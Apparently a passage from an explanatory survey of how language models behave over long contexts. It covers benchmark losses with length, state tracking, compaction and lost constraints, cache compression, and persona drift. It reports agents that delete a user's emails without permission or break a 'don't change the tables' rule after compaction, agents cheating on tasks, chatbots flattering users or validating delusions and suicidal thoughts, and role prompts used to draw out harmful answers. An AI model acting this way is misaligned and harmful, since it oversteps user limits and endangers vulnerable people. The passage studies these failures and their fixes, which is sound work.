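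Some of these scores are easy to misread. Qwen3.5-35B scored zero on MRCR at every length, even though it found 98% of planted facts at 8,000 tokens, so it probably failed to answer in the required format. On GraphWalks, four Qwen3 models that failed completely at 128,000 tokens and found no planted facts still scored 29.0%, probably because some questions have no matching points and an empty answer is correct. If so, GPT-OSS-120B did worse at that length than a model that gave only empty answers would.

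### Losses up to a million tokens

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on a wider range of abilities. Seven of these have questions at different lengths, up to a million tokens:

- retrieval, using MRCR with eight similar items
- aggregation, or combining facts scattered through the text
- reasoning, using GraphWalks
- question answering
- learning a task from examples
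- understanding and changing code
- memory of long conversations

An eighth category contains realistic document tasks at their original lengths.

For each of the seven abilities, Huang and colleagues plotted the score $s$ against the text length $\ell$, joined the points with straight lines and took the average height:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{\ell_n-\ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i)+s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}$$

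They did this once for lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and once for lengths up to a million, then combined the abilities into an overall score for each range. On average, the overall score was 24.3% lower for the longer range.

| Model | 8K to 128K | 8K to 1M | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
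| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

These percentages understate how much worse models become at a million tokens, because the longer range includes the shorter lengths. If a model scored 80 on one ability up to 128,000 tokens and then fell in a straight line to 40 at a million, its average would drop by only 22%. The document tasks also count equally in both totals, which further reduces the overall loss.

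Part of the loss, however, comes from texts that were longer than a model's window. The software cut out the middle of these texts, presumably sometimes removing the answer. GLM-4.7's score fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 66.4 to 54.4. Such sudden drops suggest that the models had reached the end of their windows.

Scores fell most on retrieval and question answering, where several models lost more than 40% of their scores. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3 on retrieval and from 74.9 to 30.5 on question answering, but still scored 98.0 on learning from examples. For most models, code scores fell least, perhaps because understanding code depends more on the text around it.

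Models that scored well on the synthetic tasks did not always score well on the practical ones. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked third on the synthetic tasks (retrieval, aggregation and reasoning) but twelfth on the practical ones, while Kimi K2.6 ranked eighteenth on the synthetic tasks and sixth on the practical ones. The choice of model for a long document therefore depends on the task as well as the length.

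### Finding a fact and tracking a state

Yen and colleagues separate three uses of a long context. Recall means finding a fact that the text states. State tracking means working out the current situation from a starting point and a series of changes. Pattern learning means using many examples to predict something, such as using a chess player's earlier games to predict their next move.

A cup-swapping game shows why tracking is harder than recall. There are five cups, with a red ball under cup 1, a blue ball under cup 3 and a green ball under cup 5.

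| Step | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Swap cups 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Swap cups 3 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Swap cups 1 and 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Swap cups 2 and 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

"Where was the red ball at the start?" is a recall question. A query about the red ball can match the sentence that mentions it, and that sentence contains the answer.

No sentence in the text answers "Where is the red ball now?" The text mentions the ball only once, when it is under cup 1. The last swap moves the ball, but the instruction "swap cups 2 and 4" doesn't mention it. To determine that this swap matters, the model must first use the earlier swaps to work out that the ball is under cup 4. If it misses the swap of cups 3 and 4, it will leave the ball under cup 3 and wrongly ignore the last swap too.

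The order of swaps among five cups affects the result, as order does in the matrix products that Sinha and colleagues tested but not in their running totals. A model probably has to write out the steps to follow a long series of swaps, as models did to multiply the matrices.

The LEAPS version has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and the question is about one table. This is one of 12 LEAPS datasets, six for state tracking and six for pattern learning. Others involve coins moving between piles, orders in a simulated market and changes to real programs. Yen and colleagues tested 30 models and told them not to rely on code for the tracking tasks.

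The best models had nearly perfect recall. Gemma 4 31B found 100% of planted facts at 8,000 tokens and 99.1% at 128,000, so its recall cannot have dropped sharply for facts in the middle of the context, as it did for models in 2023. On the new tasks, scores fell by as much as 80% between those lengths.

The next table gives standardized scores. Zero is the average over all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The last row shows the scores for simple guesses, such as picking a cup at random.

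| Model | Tracking, 8K | Tracking, 128K | Patterns, 8K | Patterns, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.31 | −0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Simple guesses | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

The three leading models were about equally good at tracking over short texts but differed much more over long ones. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better than simple guesses on the cups, coins and market tasks. All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, so the current limit may be higher.

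Yen and colleagues varied two of the tasks to see what makes them hard. When most steps in the coins task were swaps instead of additions and removals, some scores on short texts fell by up to half. At 128,000 tokens, the four models in this comparison scored about 60% on both versions, less than they would have scored by answering with the starting numbers. In the market task, listing the events in reverse order made almost no difference. This suggests the models were not working through the events one by one, since doing so would probably be harder with the list reversed.

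A longer text contains more examples of a pattern, which should make the pattern easier to learn, and some models did improve at first as length increased. Gemini 3.5 Flash performed best at 64,000 tokens and then declined, so beyond that length the extra examples no longer made up for the difficulty of using them.

Training on long documents seems to improve recall much more than state tracking. ProLong-8B, a model built for long contexts, found 95.1% of planted facts at 128,000 tokens, compared with 54.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama may have been at a disadvantage because that length is the limit of its context window. In state tracking, the two models scored −0.43 and −0.45, no better than guessing.

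To stay coherent over a long story, a model has to track changes as well as recall facts. A character's eye colour is usually a fact it can recall, but the character's location after twenty chapters of travel may not be stated in any sentence, so the model has to infer it from earlier events. A model that is excellent at recall can still get the location wrong.

### When reasoning runs out of room

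Yen and colleagues found that reasoning models often did worse at state tracking than their base models, even though written reasoning should help with it. For Qwen3.5-35B, the difference depended on length.

| Version of Qwen3.5-35B | Tracking, 8K | Tracking, 16K | Tracking, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.46 | 0.29 | −0.20 |
| Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.23 | −0.93 |

Reasoning helped at 8,000 tokens, but at longer lengths the model often used up its allowance of about 16,000 reasoning tokens before answering. In one cup-swapping problem, it was copying out the swaps for every table and had passed table 800 when it ran out of tokens.

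A better method, copying only the swaps that involve the table in question, would probably have fitted. A text of 128,000 tokens holds some 10,000 swaps at about a dozen tokens each, but only about 100 involve that table, so copying them would take about 1,200 tokens. The model would still have to find them all, which is a demanding retrieval task.

A larger allowance did not solve the problem. When Yen and colleagues raised it from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, scores sometimes rose, but they levelled off between 16,000 and 32,000. Reasoning models also generalised from too little evidence. In a task about predicting market movements, GPT-OSS-120B found that the answer matched the last number in two examples, treated this as the rule and did not use the rest of the text.

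These results do not mean that reasoning is generally harmful in long contexts. Huang and colleagues ran three models with and without reasoning, using each developer's recommended settings. The table shows their overall scores.

| Model | Reasoning | 8K to 128K | 8K to 1M | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No | 63.1 | 50.6 | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 64.3 | 47.1 | 27% |
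| Kimi K2.5 | No | 60.1 | 40.6 | 32% |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 64.3 | 44.3 | 31% |
| GLM-5 | No | 49.5 | 37.3 | 25% |

Across all 26 models, those with reasoning tended to lose a smaller share of their scores as texts grew longer. Within these three pairs, that was true only of Kimi K2.5, so the overall trend may partly reflect which companies' models use reasoning. But all three models scored higher with reasoning, even when text lengths ranged up to a million tokens.

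## From 2023: working past the end of the context window

A long conversation or task can outgrow even a million-token window, and the software around the model then has to shorten the input. The simplest method is truncation, which cuts off the oldest text regardless of its content. It takes no extra computation, but people often state their goals and conditions at the start, so a user's penicillin allergy could be among the first details removed. The alternatives are to store old text outside the window, replace it with a summary, or compress its keys and values.

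### MemGPT

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, moved text between the window and a database, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. Their system divides the prompt into three parts:

- fixed instructions, which include how to use the database
- a small block of notes that the model can edit
- recent messages, preceded by a summary of older ones

When the prompt fills 70% of the window, the software warns the model, which can then save important facts to its notes or to storage. When the window is full, the software removes enough messages to free about half of it, and the model writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The database keeps every message word for word. The model can retrieve messages by calling a search function, and the software adds the results to the end of the prompt.

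If the user asks about antibiotics long after the message mentioning the allergy has left the window, the model can search for "allergy" and read the original message. This works only if the model runs the search, and it may not do so when nothing in its window indicates that a crucial fact is in storage. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this failure "memory blindness".

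Packer and colleagues tested recall with questions about five earlier conversations. Without MemGPT, the models saw only a summary of those conversations.

| Model | Correct with a summary | Correct with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

Searching the original messages worked much better than relying on a summary, but no model was tested with the full history in its context window. Each conversation had about a dozen messages. At 50 tokens per message, the average that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere, all five conversations would take about 3,000 tokens and fit in any of these models' windows. The questions also referred explicitly to an earlier conversation, so the need to search was obvious.

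### Compaction in coding agents

Coding agents mostly use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary so that work can continue. AWS's *Compaction*, a guide for developers who use Claude models through Amazon, lists the steps:

1. The server detects that the input has passed a set number of tokens.
2. The model writes a summary of the conversation.
3. The server puts the summary in a marked block.
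4. The model continues from the summary, and on later requests the server drops everything before that block.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that agents usually compact at 90% to 95% of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives a default of 90% for a British government tool that tests models. Developers can choose a much lower limit. An example in OpenAI's *Compaction* uses 200,000 tokens, and Anthropic allows any limit from 50,000 tokens up. Compacting early can make sense because response quality declines as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

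Summaries generally cover the goal, the progress and the next steps, and some agents also keep the latest messages or the current files word for word. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a milder method, which deletes old tool results, such as file contents, by a fixed rule. The agent can usually open the file again if it needs to.

Some developers train models to work this way. According to Salle and colleagues, the company Cursor has its Composer model summarize its own work during reinforcement learning. If a summary omits something the model needs, the model is less likely to finish the task and earn the reward, so training should favor more useful summaries. ReSum, a research system, trains a separate summarizer and teaches the agent to reason from the summarizer's output. MemAgent trains a model to read a long text in pieces while rewriting a fixed-length memory. Such training can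 improve only what the reward measures. If no test checks whether the agent followed a user's condition, the model earns just as much reward when its summary omits that condition.

### How a constraint disappears

Suppose a user gives a coding agent this request: "Make the sales report load faster. Don't change the database tables, because the billing program uses them too." After 180,000 tokens of work, the agent writes a summary:

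> The goal is to make the sales report load faster. Removing two slow queries cut loading time from 9 seconds to 5. The next step is to find out why the orders table is slow.

Every statement is true, but the warning about the tables is missing. The agent examines the orders table and finds that splitting it in two would help. It splits the table, updates the report and runs the report's tests, which all pass. Loading time falls to 2 seconds, and the agent says it has finished. That night the billing program fails because it can't find the old table.

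Before compaction, the agent's plan to split the table could have produced queries that matched the warning's keys, but compaction removes those keys. The agent can recover its progress by rereading the program, but no file contains the rule, and nothing in the summary suggests that a rule is missing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes more generally that such errors can't be detected from the compacted context alone.

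After a user publicly reported that an agent had deleted her emails, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the next message was only an instruction to continue.

In 100 sessions, the model never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterward. The summary kept the constraint against this in only 25 sessions, and the model broke it in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the constraint right after compaction, the model still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One summary had misstated the task as deleting spam and promotional emails, so the wrong goal may have persisted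 even with the constraint restored.

### What summaries forget

Wang and colleagues then added constraints to texts of about 100,000 tokens and found that, on average, 17% survived compaction. Truncating the text to its last five turns preserved none of the constraints placed at the start. Summaries kept more of the constraints in shorter texts, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set of agent transcripts. Constraints near the end also survived more often, and marking constraints as important helped somewhat.

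The problem is probably less severe in ordinary use than the 17% figure implies. Many of the texts were assembled from separate conversations, 128 on average in the chat set, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an early instruction as outdated. However, the researchers also tested 126 constraints that were already part of real programming tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Of 269 constraints, 81% survived the next compaction. The losses were uneven:

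| Type of constraint | Lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue rather than on constraints, which matter only for continuing correctly. The length of the history may also contribute. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model summarizing 96,000 tokens attends poorly to the whole text and writes short, inconsistent summaries.

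Repeated compaction makes losses more likely, because each summary draws on the last one. If a constraint had an 81% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have a 35% chance of surviving five. Salle and colleagues measured such losses in tasks where agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. Summaries were missing an average of 0.92 rules after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. Some of this increase may come from the mix of models, since those that compact most often contribute most of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51, although the instructions for the summary asked for constraints. The agents that cheated started before their first compaction, so they didn't start because a summary had left out the rules.

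Wang and colleagues greatly reduced the losses by no longer relying on the summarizer to preserve constraints. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a separate list, which the software attaches to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of constraints. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that obeyed the constraint rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

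### Results on long tasks

An agent can lose instructions without scoring lower. Salle and colleagues ran agents on long research and programming tasks and varied how soon they compacted their context. With a limit of 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, compared with at most about twice with a limit of 380,000. GPT-5.4 scored about the same with either limit. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the lower limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

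They also compared ways of compacting at 160,000 tokens, and none clearly beat an ordinary summary by the same model. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6's score on PaperBench did not clearly change, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it did not help. The agent could already reread its own programs, and it may have had nothing to indicate what else to look for. The comparisons used only three papers, with two runs of each, so they could easily have missed moderate differences.

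Such tasks suit compaction because the goal is fixed and most of the work is in files. Summaries do far worse when an answer depends on the whole text. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a web research test but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where nearly every line of the input matters.

Agents can also keep notes in files as they work. Notes written early do not have to pass through a series of summaries, and they can outlast a single session. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to persistent notes improved the model's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times more than it improved that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. The benefit of notes seems to depend on how well a model writes and uses them. Anthropic did not give the underlying scores or compare notes with summaries, so the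 result does not show which method is better.

In ordinary chat, a condensed history can work as well as the full one. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) had a model condense the history in the background while the conversation continued. This removed up to 72% of the tokens in ten-turn conversations, and accuracy across 13 models stayed the same or improved. Ten turns is very short compared with an agent's work, so there was much less information to lose.

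### Cartridges

Compression can also work directly on keys and values, without a text summary. Cache eviction keeps some of the original entries, but *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains new ones. A cartridge is a small cache that stands in for a long document. It starts as the keys and values of the document's first few hundred or thousand tokens, and training adjusts them while the model's weights stay fixed.

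Training a cartridge to predict the document's own text let the model recite the document almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model answered other kinds of question poorly. The researchers therefore had the model write questions and answers about short pieces of the document. For each piece $c$ and the conversation $x$ about it, training adjusts the cartridge $Z$ to minimize

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid c,x_{<i})\ \|\ P_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)$$

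Here $P$ is the model's prediction for the next token with the piece in its context, and $P_Z$ is its prediction with only the cartridge. Training reduces the KL divergence between them, the measure of difference introduced in the first section, so the model learns to respond as if the document were in its context.

Cartridges matched the quality of having the full document in context with 38.6 times less memory on average. The saving ranged from about 10 times for dense medical records to 100 times for scientific papers. Because training uses short pieces of the document, the whole document can be longer than the context window. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 128,000-token window, used a cartridge for a 484,000-token textbook to translate from Kalamang, a language with few speakers. It translated as well as it did with a 60,000-token version that people had cut down to the relevant parts.

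However, training one cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight high-end processors. That is reasonable for a manual that thousands of people consult, but too slow for a conversation that changes with every message.

### Attention Matching

Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, replaced most of this training with direct calculation. Their method keeps a small selection of the original keys and computes new values for them, so that attention gives nearly the same output as before. It also gives each remaining key $k'_j$ a weight $w_j$, chosen so that for typical queries

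$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}e^{q\cdot k_i}\ \approx\ \sum_{j=1}^{t}w_j\,e^{q\cdot k'_j}$$

where $T$ is the original number of entries and $t$ the new one. (The keys here absorb the usual scaling.)

The weights keep the compressed text from losing influence. Suppose an old passage and a new message have four entries each, all with equal scores, so the passage gets half of the attention. If the passage shrinks to one entry, its share falls to one fifth. Counting that entry four times restores the share to one half, and setting its value to the average of the four old values restores the output. The four scores would differ for other queries, so the method fits the weights and values to many queries at once. It gets these queries by having the model repeat the text and, in slower versions, respond to a few prompts about it.

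The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on questions about scientific papers, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answers. The model scored 44.4 with the full text and 10.4 without it.

| Cache kept | Text summary | Eviction (adapted H2O) | Attention Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 31.0 | 41.6 |
| 1% | not tested | 18.8 | 33.8 |

Detailed questions about a document are hard to answer from a summary, because any detail may matter. The advantage over summaries would probably be smaller for an agent that needs only its goal and current progress. For a 60,000-token text, the fastest version takes about 15 seconds and the most accurate about 12 minutes. Cartridges were still more accurate on medical records at a hundredth of the original size.

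Agents make compression harder still, because the software has to compress each result before it is clear what the agent will need. In *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) cut each completed turn to 20% of its cache entries. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B with eviction on two search tasks.

| When the software cut a turn | BrowseComp-Plus score | Turns | WideSearch score | Turns |
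|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 46.0 | 20 | 44.6 | 24 |
| Immediately | 32.8 | 51 | 24.6 | 82 |
| One turn later | 44.0 | 38 | 37.3 | 39 |

Waiting one turn lets the software choose entries using real queries from the agent's next step. A different method that chooses entries immediately did just as well on BrowseComp-Plus (45.3) but worse on WideSearch (24.3). Even with the delay, the agent took many more turns, perhaps because it had to search again for details it had lost.

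### Summaries that people can't read

In the sales report example, a user who reads the summary can notice that the warning is missing and add it back. A cartridge is only a set of numbers, so nobody can read it to find what is missing. OpenAI's compaction service also returns an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Developers can't tell whether the item holds text or something else, and they can't check it for missing instructions.

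Compression can preserve those instructions even when its output is unreadable. According to a code change by the developer seratch (2025) for OpenAI's agent software, the service leaves user messages unchanged and compresses everything else. If so, the warning about the database tables would survive word for word, although the agent's reasons for earlier decisions might not.

Readable summaries help only if someone compares them with the original, and few people will do that during a task with 20 compactions. Software could compare them automatically, as the judging models did in both studies of lost constraints. An unreadable state can be checked only by asking the model questions, such as whether it may change the tables, and the person asking has to remember the rule.

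## From 2023: changes of character in long conversations

A model can stay consistent about facts throughout a long conversation and still depart from the character or instructions it started with. Researchers call this persona drift. It became widely known in February 2023, when Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing.

### Bing's long sessions

Within about a week, users were sharing conversations in which the chatbot expressed anger, fear and confusion. Prakash (2023) cites one from the Washington Post in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" when the user turned out to be a journalist. According to *Bing Unbound*, it told New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other. GeekWire noted that Roose wrote that the exchange had unsettled him too much to sleep.

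Microsoft's post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, linked such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft offered two explanations: a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

On February 17, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 per user a day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) reports that the limits rose to 6 turns per session and 60 a day four days later, and Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports a later rise to 10 and 120. The limits were crude, but most users found their answers within five turns, and emptying the context removed whatever had built up in it.

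### Why the history matters

The model's weights are the same in the fiftieth turn as in the first, but the text it continues now includes all the earlier messages and replies. If the opening instructions have 500 tokens and each exchange adds 400, the instructions make up 56% of the text after one exchange and 2.4% after 50. By then, the model's own replies may fill much of the rest.

Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft, quoted by the blogger Willison, said Bing looks for the most probable continuation given all the data it has. Each reply then makes similar ones more likely, as in self-conditioning. If a user accuses the chatbot of lying and it replies defensively, its next reply will probably be defensive too, especially if the user answers more sharply.

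### Instructions that fade within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured drift by having two copies of a model talk to each other. Each copy started with a different instruction. For example, one was told "Always reply in French" and the other was told to be joyful. After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round and replaced the message to the first copy with a test question, such as what it does in London as a tourist. A program then scored the answer. For the French instruction, it estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

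The researchers wrote 100 instructions about language, character, answer format, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each copy gradually followed its own instruction less and began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could pick up only from the other copy's messages. This result supports the view that a model continues the conversation as a whole.

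Li and colleagues suspected that attention to the opening instructions declines over a conversation. In the attention head they plotted, the instructions' share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next, whereas evenly spread attention would have made it shrink smoothly as the text grew. The user's messages therefore seemed to draw more attention away from the instructions than the model's own text did.

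The two declines occur together in the measurements, but Li and colleagues call the causal link a hypothesis. Their plot covers one attention head in the 24th layer of LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model than the one whose drift they measured. They also give a geometric argument for the pattern, but it assumes a simplified transformer without feed-forward steps.

They then tried raising the attention by force. If the instructions have a share $\pi$ of a head's attention, their method, split-softmax, changes it to

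$$\pi'=\pi^{k},\qquad 0\le k\le 1$$

and scales down the weights of all other tokens to make room. With $k=0.5$, a share of 10% becomes 32%. This made the model follow its instructions better, but stronger settings lowered its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Simply repeating the instructions before the user's messages worked better late in the conversation, while split-softmax worked better early on. More attention to an instruction could help whatever the cause of the drift, so the improvement doesn't settle the question.

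### The Assistant Axis

A developer can instruct a model to reply in French, but the model acquires its default character, the helpful assistant, in training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester, a ghost and a hive. Five prompts for each role and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model discarded the answers that did not express the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the remaining answers to get a role vector $r_i$, and they did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference

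$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i$$

where $N$ is the number of roles that the model played fully. The dot product of an internal vector with $v$ gives its position on the axis.

The direction along which the role vectors varied most was closely aligned with $v$ in all three models, so the researchers had not simply imposed $v$ on the data. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. Gemma's base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, varied along nearly the same directions, so assistant training seems to build on characters the model has already learned from its training text.

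To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant's end when they helped with programming or writing. They moved away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. They moved furthest when users made emotional disclosures, asked them to describe inner experience or requested a particular literary voice.

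The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from one reply to the next. On this evidence, the model's position depends more on what the user has just asked than on where the model was before, and practical questions can bring it back. However, users also write in response to the model's earlier replies. Li and colleagues asked the same test question in every round and still found a decline, so the latest message can't explain all of the drift.

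Moving along the axis does not in itself make a model harmful. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. In one simulated conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

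Lu and colleagues limited the movement with a method they call activation capping. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and a minimum position $\tau$, the software replaces each internal vector $h$ with

$$h'=h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\ 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 5, a vector at position 2 moves to 5 and one at position 7 stays at 7. The software applied this adjustment in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

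Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used an assigned character to draw out harmful answers. It did not lower the combined score on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so many would still succeed with it. The evidence for long conversations is limited to a handful of replayed cases, in which the capped models questioned the delusions and suggested contact with other people. None of the three models was among the most capable, none used reasoning tokens, and most of the users were simulated.

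### Models talking to each other

Another model's messages, like a user's, may pull a model away from its usual character. In 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols in more than 90% of conversations. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied slightly more warmly than the other had, so a small bias grew with every turn.

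In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) tested whether other models have such end points. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between copies of the same model and then between different models. They converted every reply into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mainly differences in style and approach.

Debates between copies of the same model began in much the same region whichever model was used, but each model's debates ended in a different region. The regions barely changed when the researchers repeated some debates or removed the assigned sides. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, by analogy with stable states in physics, although 20 turns are too few to show that a conversation would stay there.

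For debates between different models, they measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual end point. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the end points of models A and B when each debates itself, and $m_A$ is where A ends when it debates B, the pull on A is

$$\alpha_A=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means that A did not move towards B's end point, and 1 means that it moved all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Across 17 pairs, the end points were 24% closer together than when each model debated itself.

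The models also passed habits on to their partners. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. The models moved partly toward a point between their usual end points, but they also moved a long way in other directions. Similar style did not imply agreement, since Grok 4.1 kept an extreme position while its replies came to resemble its partner's.

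### Coding sessions of thousands of steps

The programming conversations in the Assistant Axis study had at most 15 turns. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, some with thousands of steps. They compared 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps.

At 12 points in the session, the researchers copied the history and added an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. They discarded each copy afterward so that no question could influence a later one. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length as the history. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real history.

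After the filler, one model wrote that it had no preferences and scored 3, but after the coding session it chose Python and scored 0. Much of the measured drift is a similar change in manner that many users would not mind. The models' answers to questions about identity hardly drifted, so they still identified themselves as AI systems.

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Among models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted its size. All 23 models received a history that Claude had written, so for most of them the test measures how they respond to another model's manner, not how they would drift in their own sessions.

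The result was weaker across the full collection of 57 sessions, where Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.165. Judging models from five families scored the answers, and their scores differed even on whether the average was above zero. The scores were more consistent about which models drift most. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

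Drift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions, and it then declined slightly instead of building up with length. Most tests gave the model only about 30,000 characters of history at a time, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but the pattern was the same with complete histories. Shuffled sessions and sessions about other projects had about the same effect, so the models were responding to coding work in general rather than to anything particular in their own past.

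This may explain why compaction didn't help. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by 0.03, within the margin the researchers had set in advance for no meaningful effect. A summary of a coding session is still about coding, so it can keep the model writing in the same manner even if it drops most of the details.

Drift did cause some practical problems. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Claude models they focused on broke the format more often after the real history than after filler. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote far longer answers, in the worst cases more than ten times as long.

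### When to remind a model, and of what

Ding and colleagues restored the assistant's manner with a reminder of about 78 tokens. In it, they told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of the required output format. Nearly all models then scored close to 3, and the effect lasted throughout the periods tested.

The result is weaker than it looks because some test questions were about preferences, and the reminder contained the answers. With other output formats, a similar message that didn't mention the model's character worked just as well. The reminder probably reinforces instructions in general rather than specifically reversing drift.

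Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared different reminders and times to give them. In their September study, four models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Such simulated students can help test teaching software, but only if they stay in character. There were 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, counting each message as a turn. After every four turns, four judging models rated 18 kinds of behaviour, which gave a total between 0 and 54.

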